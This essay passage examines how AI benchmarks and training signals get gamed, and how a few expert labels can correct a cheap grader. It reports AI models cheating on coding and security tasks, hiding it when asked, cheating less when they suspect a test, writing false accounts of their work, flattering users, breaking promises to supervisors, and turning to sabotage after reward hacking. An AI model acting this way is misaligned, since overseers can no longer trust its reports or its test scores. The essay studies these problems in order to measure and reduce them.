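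Maintainers also try to game their own rubrics before the benchmark goes into use. Each looks for a bad solution that would pass, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes an unusual but correct solution to make sure it passes. Cognition keeps the tasks private and reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. That figure comes from Cognition's own analysis of agents' work, and a blind review like METR's would be a stronger check. Epoch AI, a research group that rates benchmarks, labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* and the newer benchmark "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

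In October 2026 Cognition introduced larger tasks and stricter rubrics. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the old and new versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

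Five of the models finish in the same order both times. The exception is SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which drops from third to last. Cognition had put the 50.0% at the top of its launch announcement, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

This would be expected if Cognition had fitted SWE-2 to the older version, which can happen without any training on the test tasks if staff keep choosing whichever training method scores best. But SWE-2 may instead be weaker on large tasks. The new version's reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. On Terminal-Bench 4, another difficult benchmark, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although the two were less than a point apart on FrontierCode 1.1.

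### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in an October 2025 paper of the same name. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and people judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each on about 21%.

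Luck can't explain this rise, since a score of 41.3% on 240 projects has a margin of error of only about 6 points. But the rise doesn't show that the index resists gaming, because scores go up both when agents do better work and when they get better at impressing the judges. The low scores of 2025 are not evidence of resistance either, since they showed only that the projects were hard, as SWE-Bench Pro was at first.

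Researchers used a second test to find out how much of the rise in Kentucky's test scores was real. A similar check here would give agents new projects for live clients, because the clients in the index have already paid a freelancer and don't have to rely on the agent's version. It would record whether the new clients paid, asked for corrections and were still using the work a year later. If those results improved as much as the index, that would be good evidence that the index resists gaming.

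Even so, much of the gain is probably genuine. The researchers keep nearly all the projects private, and the work is so varied that one trick is unlikely to succeed on many of them. A person also inspects every result, although someone comparing two building plans may miss a mistake that a builder would find.

### How often models cheat

Reading the record of an agent's actions is a more direct way to find undeserved passes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. In the third of runs that used neutral instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs.

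The neutral instructions didn't forbid the shortcuts that the audit counted as cheating, so some of the models may have misunderstood what the tester wanted, as with the chess engine. Even if they did, 41.5% is not a valid measure of skill. Misunderstanding also can't be the whole explanation, because eight models still produced passes by cheating when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Those instructions did reduce the share of runs with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

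The UK's AI Security Institute also found that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on more ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Two newer Google models had rates of 8.0% and 18.6% in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

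Each cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both got 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The average doesn't show a buyer whether such a model cheats occasionally on every kind of task or so often on one kind that nobody should trust it there. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million similar runs.

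### What a low rate proves

The same two Claude models looked quite different in another set of scenarios, where Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In a small experiment from the same source, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a scenario designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when an extra line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

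The post calls these results very tentative, since the research took only a couple of days. If they hold up, a falling cheating rate becomes hard to interpret. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it recognises a test and in 34% when it doesn't. If it recognises half of its developer's tests, the measured rate is 20.5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 9.7%, although both versions would cheat in 34% of similar jobs outside testing.

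A less worrying explanation for the drop is that the extra line may have made clear that the model's conduct mattered as well as its result. The warnings in Kouremetis's audit made much the same point openly and reduced cheating by a similar amount. A researcher could separate the two explanations by using the extra line to ask for honest work without mentioning a test.

Fable's low rate also nearly led the post's author to distrust the grader. In the few runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanation of its work seemed honest, so the author at first suspected a bug. The code showed that the explanation was false. An expert who had read only the explanation would have approved the work.

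Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they know they are being tested. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings suggested that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly American levels in a few months.

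Testing agents one at a time can miss cheating that spreads between them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated on their own cheated in 94% of cases after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

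A model may cheat less when it suspects a test, so a low cheating rate is good evidence only about conditions like those of the test. A high rate is easier to interpret, because a model that cheats even when it may suspect a test is unlikely to cheat less when it doesn't suspect one.

### Leaderboards based on public votes

Public voting seems to offer human judgement for little more than the cost of an automatic test. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Developers pay nothing for votes from millions of people, and they cannot look up the answers in advance.

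Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that the site had let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

If all 27 versions had been equally good, the highest-rated one would still have scored about two standard errors above its true rating through luck, or about 20 points with a standard error of 10. Further votes on the published model gradually remove this advantage. But the versions may also differ in style, and more votes don't correct for voters' tendency to favour long, neatly formatted answers even if they are no more accurate.

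Access to the votes was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available parameters together received less than a third. In one experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar requests.

Public votes are easier to game than a maintainer's review, though both are human judgements. A maintainer knows the project and will have to maintain the code, whereas a voter may spend a few seconds on an answer and never check whether it was right.

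### What benchmarks can still do

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. One reason, Hardt has argued, is that benchmarks can rank models reliably even when the scores themselves are unreliable.

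The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old set, but their ranking hardly changed, even though researchers had been competing on the old set for years.

The FrontierCode results partly fit this pattern. The two leading models stayed well ahead on the new version, and the model that lost its place came from the company that runs the benchmark. Grok, Gemini and Muse had been within a point of each other, so their unchanged order means little. Gaming preserves a ranking if it raises every model's score by about the same amount, but not when one developer has seen more of the answers or has tried 27 versions while a rival tried one.

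A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two models, but one deciding whether to let an agent merge code without review needs to know how often the code is good enough. METR's maintainer reviews and tests produced very different estimates of that rate.

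## What happens when AI systems are trained on cheap signals

Training can make a rare trick common because it uses each score to change the model, whereas a benchmark usually just compares finished models. Suppose a coding model's honest attempts pass half the time, but one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that always passes. On a benchmark, the trick raises the pass rate by only 0.05 percentage points. Now suppose a developer trains the model in rounds, and each round weights every kind of attempt by how often it passes. The trick passes twice as often as honest work, so the odds of the model using it double every round. After ten rounds, the model uses the trick in about half of its attempts, and after 20 rounds, in 99.9% of them.

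Real training moves in smaller, noisier steps, but it can involve millions of attempts. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models on four games with different loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### How true quality rises and then falls

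Tracking true quality through such training would take a great many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and called them "gold" scores. They used this model to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the large one to score the language model's answers.

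The small model's scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *R* be the gain in gold score over the original language model, and let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of optimisation pressure introduced earlier. Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas:

- choosing the best of *n* answers: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

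Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the small model's errors then reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. It disappears at *d* = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers, so nobody is likely to search that far. Training can go too far much more easily, because *d* grows roughly in line with the number of training steps. By the second formula, the gain is gone once *d* reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. A developer who trains for 2.7 times too long would therefore lose everything the training had achieved. (A given *d* doesn't mean the same under both methods, since reinforcement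 learning needs a larger *d* both to improve the answers and to spoil them.)

Random error alone would not produce this fall. In the earlier example of 100 candidates with normally distributed errors, harder selection always raised the average target value. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation pushes answers beyond the range the small reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

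Penalizing the model for drifting from its original version gave no better results than stopping training earlier. Larger reward models helped, and so did more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between the two scores, but the researchers found no simple formula for the improvement. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

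Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training and build a new reward model from them. If they do this in *k* equal stages and α and β stay the same, the formula adds β*d* ln *k* to the gain. Four stages would then give 2.4 times the single-stage peak gain at the same total distance. Gao and colleagues present this as a simplified calculation and did not test it.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formulas. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model to satisfy a weaker judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that learn directly from preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in *d*.

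### What more ratings buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. They prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed quality, that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√(min{ln *M*, *K*}),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *d*². When *K* is small, too little optimisation limits the gain. Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, the ratings contain too little information to support further improvement, and more pressure risks making the answers worse.

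To test this, they treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Curves proportional to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. The evidence for √(ln *M*) over ln *M* is weaker, and the two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest reward model.

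If the gain is proportional to √(ln *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Doubling the number to 600,000 adds less than 3%. A developer can therefore increase gaming resistance by collecting more ratings, but each further improvement takes many more ratings than the last. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human ratings or with a model that training changes, since they only selected or reweighted existing answers.

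### The update that flattered its users

These experiments define the large reward model's scores as correct, so they can't show what happens when people give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of giving good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

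OpenAI had added a reward signal to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. These ratings seemed useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update included other changes, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

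The checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it. The experts' doubts were few and vague, but the model had not been trained to satisfy expert testers.

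OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Ratings after the consequences

Shoppers may rate a chatbot's advice highly before they find out whether the product suits them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to ask for the rating afterwards. They trained small language models as shopping assistants on 10,000 comparisons from simulated customers, played by a larger model. Each customer chose between three products and relied on the assistant for information about them. The customer's true benefit was −1 for a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

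When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction, but their true benefit fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did.

In the other version, customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before they rated the assistant. Satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and true benefit ended above zero. The assistant trained this way told the same customer that no product had an 8K screen. In a study with human participants, training on delayed ratings also led to higher satisfaction and benefit.

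An AI model simulated the outcome, so nobody had to wait for a delivery. Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the reason to lie, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant said. If the simulator checks the product's real features, inventing a feature can't improve the simulated outcome. This gives developers some of the benefit of a slow signal at the speed of a fast one. But the results of medical or personal advice would be much harder to simulate than those of a claim that is easy to look up, such as whether a screen is 8K.

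### A game that researchers can replay

Strategy games allow a cleaner comparison between early scores and final results. In Freeciv, an open-source game, players build empires over many turns, and a scoreboard shows who is ahead. A player who invests in new cities may look weak at first but win later. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, saved positions from Freeciv games and had the game's built-in computer players finish each one several times. The average final score measures how good the position was.

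When Freeciv positions were compared in pairs, the one with the higher visible score led to the worse result in 26% of pairs. Across eight strategy games, this rate ranged from 8% to 68%. In Freeciv, it fell from 55% in the first tenth of a game to 8% in the last. The visible score was less reliable in longer games. Its correlation with the final score was 0.81 in 60-turn games but only 0.12 in 80-turn games.

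Six language models used as judges, including GPT-6 Astra, picked the truly better position in only 26–34% of the misleading pairs, where guessing would get 50%. They were right in 77–82% of the other pairs. About a quarter of all pairs were misleading, so the models' overall accuracy was at most about 70%, compared with 74% for always choosing the position with the higher visible score. Warning the leading models that scores could mislead raised their accuracy on the misleading pairs to only 32–38%.

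Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on the results of the replays, and it judged 77.5% of the misleading pairs correctly. A separate comparison used two judges that differed only in the source of their labels. The one trained on replay results got 61% of these pairs right, while the one trained on a leading AI model's judgments learned that model's mistakes and got 39%.

But a better judge did not always produce a better player. The researchers trained an agent first on the last 20 turns of games, then the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. The table shows how much two of these stages raised the final score, and the score after all the training.

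| Signal used in training | Gain, last 80 turns | Gain, full game | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible score | 0.8 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| Final result only | 5.0 | 2.9 | 23.2 |
| Replay-trained judge | 8.9 | 2.8 | 21.3 |
| Visible score early, judge later | – | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| Final result early, judge later | – | 5.2 | 23.4 |

The judge was by far the best signal in the middle of the game, where misleading positions are common and its ratings separate good positions from bad. In the opening turns its ratings provided little information, and the visible score was a better guide. By the end of training, the players trained on the different signals were almost equally good, all far above the untrained model's 7.4.

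So a signal that gets a quarter of pairs wrong can still train a capable agent. The training pressure was also modest, at about 3,000 games per run. The visible score becomes the final score when the game ends, so an agent can't look good on the last turn and lose points later. In most jobs, the signal and the target never become the same.

### When cheating spreads

A shopping assistant that learns to please customers with false claims may become less truthful elsewhere. Liang and colleagues gave their assistants a general truthfulness test unrelated to shopping. The assistant trained on immediate ratings scored lower than the original model, while the one trained on delayed ratings scored higher.

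MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious case in November 2025. They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could game. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage in other settings, which the training had not rewarded. Further safety training on ordinary chat requests made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

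Preventing the cheating stopped it from spreading to wider misconduct, and so did safety training on more varied tasks. A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. A likely reason is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to put the grader's approval above what people want, and permission to cheat removes that conflict.

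Anthropic found in separate work that it can be hard to predict which inoculation instruction will work, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Removing the loopholes is safer but takes continuing effort. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misconduct, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

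### Learning what the grader wants

A model that optimizes for doing the job well and a model that optimizes only for the grader's verdict behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped.

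In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The top row shows that the model's honesty depended on what it believed would earn a reward. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would see broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and might conclude that training had made the model more honest.

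A similar trend appeared in 14 coding tests, where the documents disagreed about harmless matters of style. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, but their preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and all these results come from a single training run. In a check on the method, a different model showed a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour after learning to cheat on tests, up from 33 before.

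*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how such a habit can spread without being rewarded directly. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the average level of a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with success. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of each action, but a trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. If attempts that involve guessing what the grader will accept pass 60% of the time and other attempts pass 50%, the odds of guessing rise by a fifth in each round of the training described at the start of this section. A model that guesses in half of its attempts would do so in 86% of them after ten rounds.

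Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Variety in the training may be one such pressure. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes a model more likely to aim for reward itself. Suppose training consists of a million attempts, divided evenly among kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one has 100,000 attempts in which to become more common, but with 1,000 kinds it has only 1,000. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all million attempts either way. In the toy model, enough variety made reward-seeking dominate even when it started out very rare.

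If the hypothesis is right, it complicates the common remedy of adding more varied tasks so that a shortcut that works on one fails on the others. Adding tasks should still weaken narrow tricks, and it also favours good general habits, such as finding out what the user needs. But a model that correctly predicts what every grader will reward earns the same rewards as one whose goal is to help, so more tasks can't distinguish the two unless some of the new graders reward something the first model fails to predict.

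## Correcting a cheap signal with a few expensive measurements

A developer who trains a model on an automatic grader's verdicts still needs to know how often the model's work is actually good. The grader's pass rate may be far too high, and experts can't read everything. But experts can judge a small random sample, and the developer can use their verdicts, called *labels*, to correct the grader's average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a general method. Its simplest form is the difference estimator, a formula survey statisticians already knew.

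Suppose the grader alone judges *N* cases, and both the grader and an expert judge another *n*. Let *g* be the grader's verdict and *s* the expert's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimated true pass rate is

(average of *g* over the *N* cases) + (average of *s* − *g* over the *n* cases).

The second average estimates the grader's typical error, so adding it cancels that error whatever its cause. The variance of the estimate is

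Var(*g*)/*N* + Var(*s* − *g*)/*n*.

The first term is small because *N* is large. The second depends on how much the grader's error varies from case to case. If a grader marked every essay exactly five points too high, a single expert mark would be enough to correct all the marks.

The *n* cases must be randomly sampled from the same kind of work as the rest. The developer also must not tune the grader on the labels later used to correct it, because the grader would then look more accurate on those cases than it is elsewhere.

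### What 200 expert labels are worth

Suppose an agent has produced 10,000 pieces of work, of which 61% are good. A grader judges all of them, and experts judge a random 200. The grader passes all 6,100 good pieces and 2,100 bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 82%. Because there are so many cases, the margin of error on that figure is less than one point, even though the figure is 21 points too high.

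In a typical sample, the experts reject 42 of the 200 pieces that the grader passed. The average gap is therefore 21 points, and subtracting it from 82% gives 61%. The table compares this grader with a better one that wrongly passes 4% of cases.

| | Experts alone | Grader wrongly passes 21% | Grader wrongly passes 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate | – | 82% | 65% |
| Average estimate after correction | 61% | 61% | 61% |
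| Variance per label | 0.238 | 0.166 | 0.038 |
| 95% margin of error, in points | 6.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Labels that experts alone would need for this margin | 200 | about 280 | about 1,100 |

The correction removes the bias with either grader, but it saves many labels only when the grader is good. At $86 a review, the average cost in GDPval, it saves about $7,000 of expert time with the worse grader and about $77,000 with the better one.

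An overseer can get a more precise estimate from the same 200 labels by using more of them on cases the grader is likely to get wrong. Suppose the worse grader has low confidence on half the cases and wrongly passes 38% of those, compared with 4% of the rest. Labeling 142 cases from the low-confidence half and 58 from the other, then averaging the two corrected estimates, gives the same precision as labeling about 285 cases at random. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 on choosing cases this way. The high-confidence half still needs some labels, since an agent may have learned to produce bad work that the grader passes with high confidence.

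### When the grader is no better than the model

Now suppose a model gets 90% of questions right. The grader agrees with the experts on 90% of its answers, wrongly passing 5% and wrongly failing 5%. These errors cancel, so the grader has no bias. But the variance of *s* − *g* is 0.10, while the variance of the experts' verdicts alone is 0.09, so the basic formula does slightly worse than ignoring the grader. The grader makes as many mistakes as the model, and half the answers it fails are correct.

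A weighted version of the formula avoids this by relying less on a poor grader. With the best weight, each expert label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels used without the grader, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. In this example, the limit is 1.25.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a grader can't reduce the number of expensive labels needed by more than a factor of two when its agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's success rate. In their tests on two benchmarks, the reduction stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. It doesn't apply where checking is much easier than doing the task, because the grader can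 then be far more accurate than the model.

Without correction, a weaker grader can also get the ranking of stronger models backwards. If the grader marks answers by comparing them with its own, a model loses a point whenever the model is right and the grader is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that on yes-or-no questions, such a grader exactly reverses the ranking of models that get right every question the grader gets right. High overall agreement with the truth doesn't prevent such mistakes. To guarantee the right order for two models whose accuracy differs by two percentage points, the grader would have to mark more than 99% of each model's answers correctly. The overseer therefore has to measure the gap between the grader's score and the true score separately for each model.

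### Predicting experiments that nobody ran

An advertiser usually wants to know about one campaign, not the average of many, and often can't run an experiment on it. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) trained a model to predict the result that an experiment would have given.

They trained the model on 2,226 effects from 998 large randomised comparisons that American advertisers ran on Meta's platforms between November 2019 and March 2020. Most comparisons measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases. The model predicted how many conversions (purchases or other desired actions) each dollar of advertising had caused. It used the campaign's settings and figures available without a control group, including last-click credit, which also counts sales that would have happened anyway.

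On campaigns outside its training data, the model explained 88% of the variation in true effects (*R*² = 0.88). Treating last-click credit as the true effect gave an *R*² of only 0.19, but last-click credit was very useful as an input to the model. With only campaign settings and total conversions, the model reached 0.46, and adding last-click credit raised this to 0.85. Last-click credit overstated the true effect by a third on average, but it ranked campaigns well, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Much of the model's advantage probably comes from learning how far to discount the credit in each situation. In travel, for example, about half of the credited conversions would have happened without the ad.

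This learning takes many experiments. The *R*² was 0.37 with 50 of the 2,226 measured effects, 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. It also fell from 0.87 to 0.72 when the model predicted for campaigns from advertisers that were not in the training data.

When Gordon and colleagues used 2019 campaigns to predict 2020 campaigns, *R*² was 21.3 percentage points lower than when they trained on other 2020 campaigns. All the data come from a period of about four months, so the drop occurred within that time. The end of the Christmas shopping season may explain part of it, but a platform that reused old experiments would face similar seasonal changes every year.

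The improvement in decisions was smaller than the difference in *R*² suggests. Suppose a manager continues a campaign only if its conversions per dollar exceed some threshold. Depending on the threshold and the outcome, the model's predictions led to a different decision from the experiment in 8–12% of cases, compared with 12–20% for last-click credit. Last-click credit mostly erred by continuing campaigns that had failed, whereas the model's errors were split more evenly between continuing failed campaigns and stopping successful ones.

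Some of the same data went into both the predictions and the measured effects, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. But the typical experiment included 7.4 million people, so this probably made little difference. The results may not carry over to search ads, where many people who click already intend to buy. Amazon uses a version of the method in its own advertising system.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms keep running small experiments in the background, without involving advertisers, to fill gaps in the training data. This would also reduce the method's dependence on campaigns that advertisers chose to test.

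### Predicting results that are years away

Even when an overseer can run an experiment, the result that matters may take years to arrive. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) introduced an index that combines several early measures into a prediction of the final outcome. An analyst fits a prediction formula to older data that contain both the early measures and the outcome, then applies it to everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

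Athey and colleagues tested whether short-term results could be used to estimate long-term effects, using data from a job training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that from the actual nine-year results. An estimate based on predicted outcomes can be more precise than one based on actual outcomes because the predictions leave out chance events in later years.

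The key assumption is Prentice's criterion, applied here to all the early measures together. Once those measures are known, knowing who had the treatment must not improve the prediction of the outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states a second assumption, that the link between the early measures and the outcome is the same in the old data as in the new experiment. If either assumption fails, the smaller standard error makes a wrong estimate look more certain.

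The first can fail when a hidden cause affects both early and late results. People with plenty of free time use an app a lot this month and are still using it next year, so old data exaggerate how much increasing use now would increase use later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can then increase early use while reducing long-term use. Facebook saw such a reversal when it removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

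Such reversals seem to be uncommon, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the long-term measure itself.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked a surrogate index of this simple kind at Netflix. The index used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average result over 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but agreement was easy because most changes had no significant effect by either measure. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit over 63 days, and these made up 65% of all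 the changes that did. None of the changes it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

A company that finds only 65% of its good changes needs about 54% more tests to find as many as before. It can run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month tests, so the faster signal could still be the better choice. But this was a fairly easy check, because 63 days is not very long and the outcome being predicted included the first 14 days.

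### Choosing which early measure to trust

Companies often choose an early measure by checking which one's effects in past experiments best matched the effects on the long-term goal. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied this choice at the online fashion retailer Zalando, using 262 experiments and 69 candidate measures.

In each experiment, the early and long-term results come from the same customers. If one group happens to contain more big spenders, both of its results will look good, even if the change being tested did nothing. Several large platforms therefore estimate this shared luck and subtract it, which gives a better estimate of how closely each measure follows the goal. Provenzano shows that this correction can still lead to a worse choice.

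In Provenzano's example, measure A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the goal and another 1.0 from shared luck, while measure B has 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting the shared luck shrinks A's lead from 0.8 (2.0 against 1.2) to 0.2 (1.0 against 0.8). The company has to estimate the totals from a limited number of experiments, and the subtraction doesn't change the uncertainty in those estimates. With a quarter of the lead, it needs 16 times as many experiments to pick A as reliably.

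Provenzano then simulated archives like Zalando's. The simulated company put two measures in the right order 82% of the time with no correction, 64% with the most thorough subtraction, and 85% with a milder correction that did not remove the shared luck.

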